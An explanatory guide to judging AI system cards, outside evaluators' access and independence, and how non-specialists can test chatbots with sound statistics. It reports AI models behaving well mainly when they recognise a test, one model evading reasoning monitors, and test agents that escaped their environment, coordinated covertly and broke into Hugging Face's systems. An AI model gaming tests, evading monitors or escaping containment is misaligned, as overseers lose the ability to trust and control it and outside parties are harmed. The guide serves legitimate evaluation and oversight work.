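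Testers can use a method called steering to try to find out whether a model behaves well only because it recognises a test. They weaken the internal signal associated with being in a test and see whether the model behaves worse. If its behaviour hardly changes, the original result deserves more trust, provided the testers found the right signal. Apollo Research notes that testers did this with Claude Mythos Preview, and argues that outside evaluators need enough access to do it too.

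AI companies can also use tasks that look less like tests. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI ran a simulation with more than 54,000 tasks from its own staff's use of Codex. Its monitoring system flagged about half as many cases of more serious misbehaviour by Astra as by GPT-5.6 Sol. Real tasks are harder for a model to recognise as a test, so these results are better evidence about everyday work than results from most invented scenarios. But the system can flag only the misbehaviour it detects, and OpenAI had found that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's, so some of the apparent improvement could be misbehaviour that the system missed.

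The problem extends beyond Anthropic. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was in a test than its predecessor did. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Readers of any recent card should therefore look for how often the model suspected a test and how it behaved when testers reduced that suspicion. If a card reports only how often the model suspected a test, a low rate of bad behaviour is mainly evidence of how the model acts when it thinks it may be watched.

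### How much do different developers disclose?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford, rates AI developers' openness on 100 yes-or-no indicators. They cover how a company built its model, the model itself, and how people use it after release. A company gets one point for each indicator on which it discloses enough. In the 2025 edition, 13 companies averaged 41 points. IBM scored highest with 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored lowest with 14 each. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power and the effects of their models after release.

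The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, publishes the AI Safety Index. For the Winter 2025 edition, its staff gathered evidence on 35 indicators in six areas, partly from a survey of the companies. Eight outside experts then graded each company. No company scored higher than a D for "existential safety", which includes plans for controlling AI more capable than people. The institute has since published a Summer 2026 edition, so anyone quoting a grade should give the edition.

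| Developer | Transparency index, 2025 (out of 100) | Safety index, Winter 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | C+ |
| Google | 41 | C |
| OpenAI | 35 | C+ |
| DeepSeek | 32 | D |
| Meta | 31 | D |
| Alibaba | 26 | D− |
| xAI | 14 | D |

The transparency index gives points for disclosure, whatever the content. A company that publishes an alarming test result earns the same point as one that publishes a good result, so IBM's 95 doesn't mean that its models are safer than Anthropic's. Each indicator is worth one point, so a minor disclosure counts as much as a major one. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but the indicators and the set of companies also changed, so the fall doesn't show by itself that the industry became more secretive.

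The safety index depends more on judgement. Eight different experts might give different grades, and people who doubt that AI will threaten human survival will object to an area devoted to that danger. The institute's campaigning gives it an interest in the subject, though its use of outside graders and published evidence makes the grades easier to challenge. Companies that answer the survey can supply evidence that others leave out, so a company's low grade may be partly due to not answering.

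For someone reading a particular card, the entries for individual indicators are more useful than the totals. If most developers disclose something and this one doesn't, the reader can ask the company about that specific omission.

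## How independent are outside evaluators?

System cards often quote outside evaluators, whose findings readers reasonably trust more than the company's own. But an evaluator can usually test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees, and the developer then has some say over the conditions. Readers need to know those conditions to judge how much to trust the finding.

### Who tests models from outside?

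METR, a non-profit that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete, also reviews developers' arguments about risk. It has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and it gives technical help to the European Union's AI Office. It has also published a critical review of the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents.

Apollo Research concentrates on deception. Its *Scheming research* lists its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception, sabotage and scheming, which means covertly pursuing a goal the user didn't set. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, builds tools for examining how models behave. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, these tests also covered attacks on computer systems and the planning of laboratory experiments.

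Two government bodies do similar work: Britain's AI Security Institute and the United States' Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small, recently renamed division of the Commerce Department. Neither sells AI or depends on AI companies for its budget, but both answer to politicians who may want their country's AI industry to do well.

### How much can an evaluator see?

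Two evaluators can both report that they "tested" a model when one used the public chatbot and the other spent weeks inside the company. The main levels of access are roughly these:

| Access | What it allows |
|---|---|
| The public product or API | Tests of what customers get |
| An unreleased model | Tests while the developer can still change the model or delay the launch |
| The model without its safeguards, and its full written reasoning | Fairer tests of dangerous capabilities, and a search for signs of deception |
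| The model's internal workings | Checks for things its answers may not reveal, such as whether it recognises a test |
| Company records and staff | Checks on whether the company follows its own rules |

If an evaluator finds a serious problem through the public product, the problem is real regardless of what else the company kept back. Finding nothing is weak evidence of safety, because a problem may appear only in places the evaluator couldn't look.

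Evaluators sometimes get several of these kinds of access at once. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which examines part of an Anthropic risk report, drew mostly on documents. METR saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. The internal draft is especially useful because it lets an outsider compare what employees told each other with what the company told the public.

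### Who chose the evaluator, and who pays?

A company that chooses its own evaluator can avoid the harshest critics, and an evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to stay on good terms with the company. This can affect a report without anyone lying, for example if the evaluator gives the company the benefit of the doubt on a close question.

Payment adds to the pressure. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting company Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will test Anthropic's models and safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture, and that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be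 better. Accenture is large enough to survive the loss of one client, but it also makes money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, so it has a wider interest in customers believing that AI is safe to buy.

METR's critics worry more about its social ties to AI companies and its lack of power over them than about payment. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) answers "No." Gyges quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. An accountant with ties that close to a client would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff, and that any authority it has over Anthropic lasts only as long as Anthropic allows.

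The last point is the strongest because it doesn't depend on anyone's character. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared evaluators inside AI companies to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but unlike a bank, an AI company can send its evaluators away.

METR has contradicted Anthropic in public, which weakens the charge that it is too close to the company to criticise it. In May 2026, METR (2026) judged that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR published both its original review and an updated one that took account of changes Anthropic planned to make, with an appendix on the differences. Its later estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research was also awkward for the company. These cases don't show whether METR has ever softened a finding.

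### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Amodei promised outside evaluators ongoing access close to an employee's. He also said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition that includes METR, responded with a letter of conditions. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reports that dozens of people signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, two of the field's best-known computer scientists. The coalition asks for the same access to systems, data, tools and workspaces that a company's internal assessors have, along with access to the board, freedom to publish and protection from retaliation. It also asks each company to bring in several evaluators with different specialities. Coalition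 members could expect to do some of this work, so they had an interest in good terms, but the conditions still make sense on their merits. For example, an evaluator with access to the board can report a finding there when the managers it works with don't want to hear it.

The companies privately sought more control than their public promises suggested. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two people familiar with the talks, who said that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Fearing that evaluators might carry trade secrets to rivals, the companies discussed having employees watch them at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Being watched could discourage staff from speaking frankly to the evaluators. The ban would deprive readers of comparisons from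 evaluators who had seen two companies and could say which had the weaker safeguards.

According to Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control until at least 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. Reuters' sources were anonymous and may have favoured one side in the negotiations, but the companies' replies support part of their account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before decide for themselves what to publish, but that it keeps a right to review and approve reports from new evaluators while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said that it didn't want to approve whole reports, that it usually removes secret details, and that evaluators can say when it has made large cuts.

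Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it would give a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its results. The team has six members, who work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto the team's conclusions, as Boero (2026) also reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies models' internal workings.

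| What the letter asked for | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| The access an internal assessor has | Close to an employee's | Within a scope agreed for each assessor |
| Freedom to publish | No veto, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions | Independent publication, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay |
| Several evaluators | Others work with Anthropic, with less access and weaker rights to publish | Four from the start |

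Anthropic has a more in-depth arrangement with one evaluator, while OpenAI divides the work among more. Both are clearly better than giving the company a right to approve reports, which would let it suppress bad news without anyone outside learning that it existed. Delays should still be monitored, because a report could come out after customers had moved on to the next model. OpenAI published the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra only ten weeks after the one for GPT-6 Astra, so a delay of that length could be enough.

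Outside evaluators working with the same company can therefore have quite different rights. METR can publish almost freely about its work with Anthropic, for example, while a newer evaluator may still need Anthropic's approval for its reports.

### How much should stay secret?

Developers have a reasonable case for some confidentiality. Anthropic argues that criminals could use some of the information relevant to its safety work, and that details of its computing power and training are commercially sensitive. Its solution is to show that information to evaluators, who then give the public their evidence and conclusions. Protecting trade secrets may also help safety. If a report explained how one company had sped up its research, rivals could copy the method, and the industry might move faster than its safeguards.

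Evaluators take the risk of leaks seriously too. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a code name.

Critics reply that the secrets and the safety evidence are often the same thing. A Reuters source who knew about past dealings with the companies said that the information evaluators need to judge a model's risk can overlap with what a company regards as crucial intellectual property. Suppose an evaluator finds that a new training method makes a model better at hiding its aims. The public would want to know about the danger, but the evaluator may be unable to describe it without revealing the method, which the company would want to protect.

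In November, METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether they mattered, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also warned that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

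That warning makes the redactions a bigger problem. Readers lose little by taking a competent evaluator's word when the evidence is clear, but when it is ambiguous they would want to check whether they interpret it the same way, and here they can't. METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up is therefore best treated as the opinion of well-informed people. A second evaluator with the same access could test that opinion without making any secrets public, which is a good argument for the letter's demand for several evaluators in each company.

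Readers can check near the top of an evaluator's report for a statement about what the company redacted. METR's report on February and March 2026 states that, apart from the exceptions it notes, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. The November statement is much less reassuring. Both are more useful than no statement, which leaves readers to guess whether anything important was removed.

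### The Hugging Face breach

In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI published its own technical report. The only outside investigation was METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR staff members and a contractor for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

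*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) lists the terms of the outside investigation into the breach. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and investigated seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. The paper explains that California requires developers to report only "critical safety incidents", which the state defines narrowly around death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. This breach began during an evaluation, so OpenAI did not have to report it under that rule, and the researchers had access because OpenAI allowed it.

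With only six days of limited access, the investigators still learned a great deal. According to the summary of their report in Zvi Mowshowitz's *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), about 1,200 agents found an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and they reached the files they were after. OpenAI had given the agents separate tasks, and InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) notes that they were meant to be isolated from one another. Instead, they set their tasks aside and organised themselves. Mowshowitz found the outside report far more revealing than OpenAI's own, which had disappointed him. He thought OpenAI's report mostly confirmed what people already knew and contained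 little reflection on the company's decisions or safety culture.

The basic account, with its counts of agents and messages, is the most reliable part, since a computer can produce those counts from records. Of the 1,200 agents that found the board, 700 (about 58%) joined the attack, but most of the agents OpenAI was testing at the time never found it. The 58% is evidence of what these agents did once they had a way to coordinate, and it would badly overstate how often an ordinary agent attacks anyone.

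The agents' motives are harder to establish. Mowshowitz reports that many of them seemed to want to help other agents, and that some also wanted to gain knowledge and abilities. But the records contain only what the agents wrote, and a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect why it acted. Researchers usually test an explanation by running the model again with one thing changed. For instance, they could remove the other agents' requests for help and see whether the model still joins in. The investigators couldn't do this because they couldn't query the main model.

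They also had little time. Three people working for six days would each have had to read almost 3,900 messages and files a day, or one every seven or eight seconds of an eight-hour day. Nobody could do that carefully, so the team must have searched, sampled or used software to help. Those methods are good at finding common behaviour but can miss rare behaviour, so a finding that many agents did something is much more reliable than a finding that none did. For example, if one message in 1,000 revealed something important and the team read 2,000 at random, it would have about a 14% chance of missing every such message (0.999²⁰⁰⁰).

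The seven agreed questions also limit the conclusions of METR's report. According to its title, the report is about the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, so it is weaker evidence about whether OpenAI's managers had ignored warnings or whether similar incidents had happened before. Anyone who says independent investigators "cleared" OpenAI on those points would need to show that one of the seven questions covered them.

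### When does more access help?

Better access doesn't guarantee a better test. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Huo (2026) reports doubts about both the state of the science and evaluators' independence. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, has similarly said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

Goyal and colleagues tried to measure what different resources are worth to an auditor. They trained small AI programs, called probes, to play the auditor, and compared how well the probes did with different combinations of access to the audited model, number of queries, and computing power, represented by the probe's size. At the lowest level of access, a probe saw only the model's answer. At the next, it also saw the raw scores behind the answer, and at the highest, it saw the model's hidden layers, the stages of calculation between a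 question and its answer.

The first task was to measure unfairness in 1,650 small programs that make yes-or-no predictions. Here the number of queries and the computing power mattered more than access to the programs' workings. The margin of error helps explain why. Suppose a lending program approves 60% of applicants from one group and 45% from another, a gap of 15 points. With 50 test applications from each group, the margin on the gap is about 19 points, so the auditor can't be confident there is a gap. With 1,000 from each group, the margin falls to about 4 points, so the auditor can establish the gap without seeing how the program works.

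The second task was to catch a developer cheating the auditor. Given a query and a reported response, the probe had to classify the response as real or as belonging to a different query. Access to the model's hidden layers was decisive, since an auditor who sees only the answers has no good way to tell that someone has swapped them. The early layers helped most, probably because they still contain a lot of detail about the question the model received.

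For the third task, the probes looked for lies told by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Detection improved a lot with the first step into the hidden layers, but little with deeper access. Extra queries and computing power helped modestly. On kinds of lie that the probes hadn't been trained on, more computing power still helped, but deeper access didn't always.

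These are simulations, most of the audited programs were tiny compared with a commercial chatbot, and other audit methods might get more out of the same resources. The study therefore doesn't establish how many queries an audit of GPT-6.2 Astra needs. Its more useful result is that one resource can sometimes replace another. If a company won't open up its model, a very large number of free queries might be a fair substitute for an auditor who is checking for bias, but it would be a poor one for an auditor who suspects the company of manipulating the evidence.

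### Government testing

A government could in principle demand access that a private evaluator has to negotiate. In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 set up a "voluntary framework" under which the government can see leading models up to 30 days before release. According to its text, the order creates no licensing requirement. But that same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for more than two weeks, and OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In October, Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, called the result a "De Facto AI Model Licensing System".

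In early November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that officials would not disclose the details of this system. Outsiders can learn very little from a company's statement that the US government has reviewed its model, because they don't know what the government tested or what would count as failing.

There are also doubts about who directs the testing. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and answer to two of the president's officials. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press article, cited two unnamed former government officials who said the White House had recently asked CAISSI officials to report informally to one of its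 offices. The centre has had no permanent leader since its last director resigned, and the director before him lost the job within days of starting. It has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others told the AP that closer ties to the president might bring the centre more attention and money. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Both may be right, since a better-funded centre could also be less independent. The end of publication is the more serious problem for outsiders, because they can no longer check the centre's tests and results for signs of political pressure.

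Britain's AI Security Institute publishes results, including some that developers would not have chosen to advertise, such as those of its cheating tests. But it needs developers' cooperation to test models before release, so it has some of the same reasons as METR to stay on good terms with them.

### Do companies act on the findings?

An evaluator can have excellent access and full freedom to publish and still change nothing. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a Harvard study from November 2026, looked for public evidence that companies respond to such findings. The study drew 1,120 separate findings about leading models from 449 evaluation reports, which government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. It classed 211 of these as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might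 pose a credible safety hazard, and 179 of those met its criteria for significant risk.

For 154 of the 179 (86%), the researchers found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented. A response counted only if it was a particular measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and the company explicitly linked it to the finding.

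That is a demanding standard, and the 86% may include warnings that companies acted on. A company may fix a problem quietly, or mention the fix in a system card without crediting the evaluator. If companies had quietly fixed half of the 154, the share left without any fix would be 43%. Half is only a guess, and the study's strongest point is that outsiders can't find out the real share. Governments did little to make companies act. According to the study, policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case led to binding action.

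The researchers recommend arrangements for AI like those in food, medicines, transport and finance, where oversight bodies have formal ways to obtain a response and check that it worked. Until those exist, outsiders can do some of the follow-up themselves. After an evaluator reports a serious problem, a reader can search the developer's next system card for the evaluator's name and the problem. If neither appears, the reader can ask the company what it changed and the evaluator whether it has tested the new version.

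## How can a non-specialist test a model?

Evaluators need a company's agreement to examine an unreleased model, but anyone can question a chatbot that is already on the market. A good test takes more patience than technical skill. Suppose a volunteer at a Sydney advice centre wants to know whether two chatbots, A and B, correctly answer renters' questions about New South Wales law. The volunteer and the results for A and B are invented.

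### Decide what counts as a pass

The volunteer first writes down a narrow question: how many common questions from New South Wales renters does the free version of each chatbot answer correctly over one week? A broader question, such as whether A is "good at law", would need a far larger test.

The next step is to set a pass mark, a list of what a good answer must contain. Ross (2026) did this for the local tenants' union in *AI & tenancy advice*. He told ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot that a landlord wanted to move back in and had given 41 days' notice by text, and asked when the renter had to leave. His list had five items, including the correct notice period (60 or 90 days, depending on the lease) and the fact that nobody has to move without a tribunal order. Only Gemini gave the correct notice periods, but its answer also included a false requirement for the landlord to make a statutory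 declaration, a formal statement with legal force. ChatGPT's answer left out the need for a tribunal order.

Ross judged all three answers broadly right. If he had required all five elements, all three would have failed, because each made a mistake about the paperwork a landlord must provide. Either standard is defensible, so a tester should choose one before seeing any answers. The choice can greatly change the reported failure rate. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study by the company Forum AI in which 90% of chatbots' answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, but only about 36% contained a factual error.

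The volunteer decides that an answer passes if it states the right rule, gives any figures correctly and mentions any condition that could change the outcome. An answer that omits such a condition can mislead even if everything it says is true. *Be cautious when using AI to understand tenancy law* (2025), from Queensland's tenancy authority, the RTA, gives the example of tenants moving out, who must normally provide their new address, but not if they are leaving because of domestic violence.

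Some mistakes are bad enough to count separately, such as inventing a law or telling renters to leave a home they could stay in. Liang, Lu and colleagues counted such errors in *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026), using 300 questions on New South Wales tenancy law. Two versions of their system each scored 83.7% for accuracy, but one made serious errors in 11.7% of its answers and the other in 8.0%. They used a small, old model, so their method is more useful today than their scores.

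### Collect 60 questions and check the answers

The questions should come from real renters, for example from the advice centre's enquiry log with personal details removed. Questions the volunteer makes up will probably be tidier than real ones, or deliberately tricky. Twelve questions on each of five subjects (bonds, rent increases, repairs, landlords' visits and ending a lease) make 60. The questions should involve different rules, because ten versions of one question mostly test the same piece of knowledge.

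For each question, the volunteer writes the correct answer, the section of the law that supports it and the date they checked it. Government advice pages are a good place to start, but Ross points out that they are someone's interpretation of the law, so the volunteer should confirm the answer in the legislation. A tenancy adviser should then check the whole answer key, since a mistake in it will lead the volunteer to mark correct answers wrong.

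Some of this work may already exist. *A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark* (2025) offers 6,853 yes-or-no questions on housing law in American states, with the statutes that support each answer. But *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) notes that the answers describe the law on 1 January 2021, so a tester today would have to check them again. A chatbot that knew nothing about housing law would also get about half of the questions right by guessing.

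A few questions should leave out a fact that decides the answer. The chatbot passes these if it asks for the fact or explains how the answer depends on it. A few more can contain a mistaken belief, as renters' questions often do. The volunteer tries the pass mark on five spare questions, fixes any problems, then emails a dated copy of the plan to a colleague so nobody can quietly change it later. The volunteer keeps the questions offline until the test is over, because chatbots that search the web could find the answer key.

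### Chat product or API?

The volunteer wants to know what renters will see, so the chat product is the right choice. Someone comparing the models themselves, perhaps to build an advice service, should use the API, which lets a tester request a snapshot by name and control more settings. Results from one may not hold for the other, especially if the chat product searches the web and the API version doesn't.

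The API also saves time. Asking two chatbots 60 questions, five times each, takes 600 conversations, or 20 hours at two minutes per conversation. A short program could do the same work overnight. At GPT-6 Astra's launch price of $50 per million output tokens, its 300 answers would cost $15 if they averaged 1,000 tokens, plus a little for the questions. Long reasoning and web searches would cost extra.

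Testers should record the product, the model name shown in its menu, the plan (free or paid), the date and time, the country, the language, and whether web search was on. In a chat product, they should also switch off memory, which carries information between conversations. CJR, a magazine about journalism, warned in April 2026 that a chatbot's memory of its users can shape the information they see.

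The volunteer starts a new conversation for each question, because a chatbot uses everything earlier in a conversation to write its next answer. They paste in the same words every time and add no hints, because even helpful additions can change the result. When researchers at the ODI, a British data institute, tested models on questions about public services, giving the models example answers to follow made them less accurate. The volunteer also alternates between A and B, so that internet problems or a change in the news affect both. They save every answer in full with its links.

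### Why do answers vary?

A model writes by calculating a probability for each possible next token and choosing one. As *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains, the choice is a weighted random draw at any temperature above zero. If "90" has a 70% chance of coming next and "60" has a 30% chance, about three in ten renters who ask the question will see "60". Each choice also affects the rest of the answer.

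Answers can still vary at a temperature of zero. Companies process many users' requests together in batches, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the size of the batch changes the order in which the computer adds up numbers. Because computers round as they go, the order can slightly change the result. Many programs give 0.6000000000000001 for 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 if they add the first two numbers first, and 0.6 if they add the last two first. Willison (2025) quotes researchers at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, who identify changes in batch size as the main cause of the variation. According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), the effect is negligible for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 but significant between 0.2 and 0.8, so it matters most when the model has more than one plausible option. In a chat product, fresh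 search results and unannounced updates add more variation.

A volunteer who repeats a question can find inconsistencies that a single run would miss. Fact-checkers at the British charity Full Fact put the same questions to several chatbots every day for ten weeks in 2026 and graded the answers to 22 of the questions by hand. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that many answers were reliable, but that chatbots sometimes gave outdated information or presented one UK nation's rules as if they applied in all four. In a handful of cases, they gave inconsistent answers.

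Disagreement between repeated answers is also a useful warning sign. *Place Matters* (2025) tested three models on the law in Los Angeles, London and Sydney and found that they invented fewer legal facts when more of their repeated answers agreed. A model can still give the same wrong answer every time, so testers still need the answer key.

The volunteer asks each question five times and counts a chatbot as right if at least three answers pass. This gives one result per question, which simplifies the later arithmetic. But a renter usually asks only once, and if three in five answers are correct, 40% of renters who ask that question get a wrong one. The volunteer should therefore also report the share of all 300 answers that passed.

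### Grade the answers blind

Graders who expect one chatbot to win may forgive its mistakes more easily. To reduce this bias, a colleague copies the answers into a spreadsheet, removes the chatbots' names and distinctive formatting, shuffles the rows and keeps a list of which chatbot wrote each answer. Nobody opens that list until the grades are final. Graders may still recognise a chatbot's style, but they will have less reason to act on it.

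Two people should grade every answer separately, then discuss their disagreements. They should report how often they agreed before the discussion. That figure can overstate how consistent their grading is, because graders sometimes agree by chance. If both pass 80% of answers, they would agree 68% of the time by chance alone (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible agreement above chance they reached. If they agree on 90% of answers, they reached 22 of the 32 percentage points possible above chance, a kappa of 0.69. The two legal experts who graded answers for Liang and colleagues averaged 0.78.

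An AI model can help with the grading when each question has a clear answer and there are too many responses for people to read. The grading prompt should include the official answer and the pass mark, since otherwise the model will grade from its own knowledge of tenancy law, which may have the same gaps. The grading model shouldn't be one of the models in the test, or closely related to one. People should grade at least 100 of the same answers blind and compare their grades with the model's, separately for right and wrong answers.

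The separate comparison matters because mistakes can cancel out. Suppose 480 of the 600 answers are right. A model grader that rejects 12 of those and accepts 12 wrong ones will still count 480 right answers, though it has misjudged 24. If most of the wrong answers it accepted came from B, the comparison of the chatbots would be unfair. For a test of this size, people should do the final grading themselves, particularly of serious errors.

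### Could the difference be luck?

After grading, the volunteer counts how often the two chatbots were right on the same question.

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 35 | 14 |
| **A wrong** | 5 | 6 |

A got 49 of the 60 questions right (82%) and B got 40 (67%). A *sign test* uses only the 19 questions that one chatbot got right and the other got wrong. A got 14 of these right. If the chatbots were equally good, each of those questions would be like a coin toss, equally likely to favour A or B. There are 2¹⁹, or 524,288, possible sequences of 19 tosses, and 16,664 of them (3.2%) have 14 or more heads. Since the volunteer would have been just as interested in a lead for B, the figure doubles to about 6.4%, usually written p = 0.06. In a spreadsheet, the formula is `=2*BINOM.DIST(5,19,0.5,TRUE)`.

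So two equally good chatbots would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in 16. (People often misread the p-value as the probability that the chatbots are equally good.) The result is suggestive but weak evidence that A is better. Researchers often use 0.05 as the dividing line, but the strength of the evidence doesn't change abruptly there. If a single question had gone to A alone instead of B alone, perhaps because of one doubtful grade, the split would have been 15 to 4 and p would have been 0.02.

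The best next step is to write 60 new questions. If they split the same way, the combined result of 28 to 10 would give p = 0.005, which is strong evidence. The volunteer shouldn't keep adding questions until p drops below 0.05, because with enough checks, p will eventually fall that low by chance.

Repeating the old questions would help much less. Asking each of 60 questions five times gives 300 answers, but they aren't independent, since a chatbot that gets a rule wrong once will tend to get it wrong every time. A standard formula estimates the equivalent number of independent answers by dividing the total by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of times each question is asked and r is the correlation between answers to the same question. If r is 0.8, the 300 answers count as about 71 independent ones (300 ÷ 4.2). If r is 1, they count as only 60.

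The same point applies to serious errors. Suppose A made none on 300 different questions. If its true error rate were 1%, this would happen only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049), so the volunteer can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. When a test finds no serious errors, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of different questions. With 60 questions it is 5%, no matter how many times the volunteer repeats them. Even 1% may be too high for a popular product. If a million renters asked for advice, 10,000 could get a dangerous answer.

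### Two tests designed by journalists

In February 2025, researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested whether eight AI search tools could identify news articles from an excerpt, and they published the study that March as *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. They chose ten articles at random from each of 20 publishers and gave each tool an excerpt from all 200, for a total of 1,600 queries. Each tool had to name the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The researchers checked by hand whether the article, publisher and address were right. The task was fair because they picked excerpts for which a Google search returned the original article in the first three results. However, few people use a chatbot this way.

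The tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly. Perplexity got 37% wrong and Grok 3 got 94% wrong. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of the 200 articles but expressed doubt in only 15 responses, and it never declined to answer. Copilot declined more often than it answered. A tool that refused every question would have an error rate of zero, so the share of wrong answers alone is a poor way to rank tools. The paid versions of Perplexity and Grok declined less often than the free ones, so they gave more right answers and more wrong ones. The volunteer in Sydney should likewise list right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately. The researchers ran each query only once and warned that a second run would probably give different outputs.

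The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC ran a larger study with journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, reported in the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, they asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 questions about the news in 14 languages, starting a new conversation for each question. The questions were based on what audiences had searched for. With the assistants' names hidden, 271 journalists graded the answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and any slant the assistant had added. A problem counted as significant if it could materially mislead a reader or had a similarly serious effect on another criterion.

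| Assistant | Answers with any significant problem | Answers with a significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

Overall, 45% of the 2,709 answers had a significant problem. Significant sourcing problems affected 31% of answers and significant accuracy problems affected 20%, so it would be wrong to report that chatbots got 45% of the news wrong. The answers all came from the same 30 questions, which makes the sample smaller than the number of answers suggests. A different 30 questions could easily have given a different total, because results varied widely by question. Leaving sourcing aside, 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war had a significant problem, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

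Two features of the study could have affected the results. The journalists began every prompt by asking the assistant to use their own organisation's reporting where possible, which few ordinary users would do. They also had a stake in the outcome, since the broadcasters want AI companies to give them more control over their work and clearer credit for it. Hiding the assistants' names helps prevent graders from favouring one over another, but it can't stop a grader from being harsh on all four.

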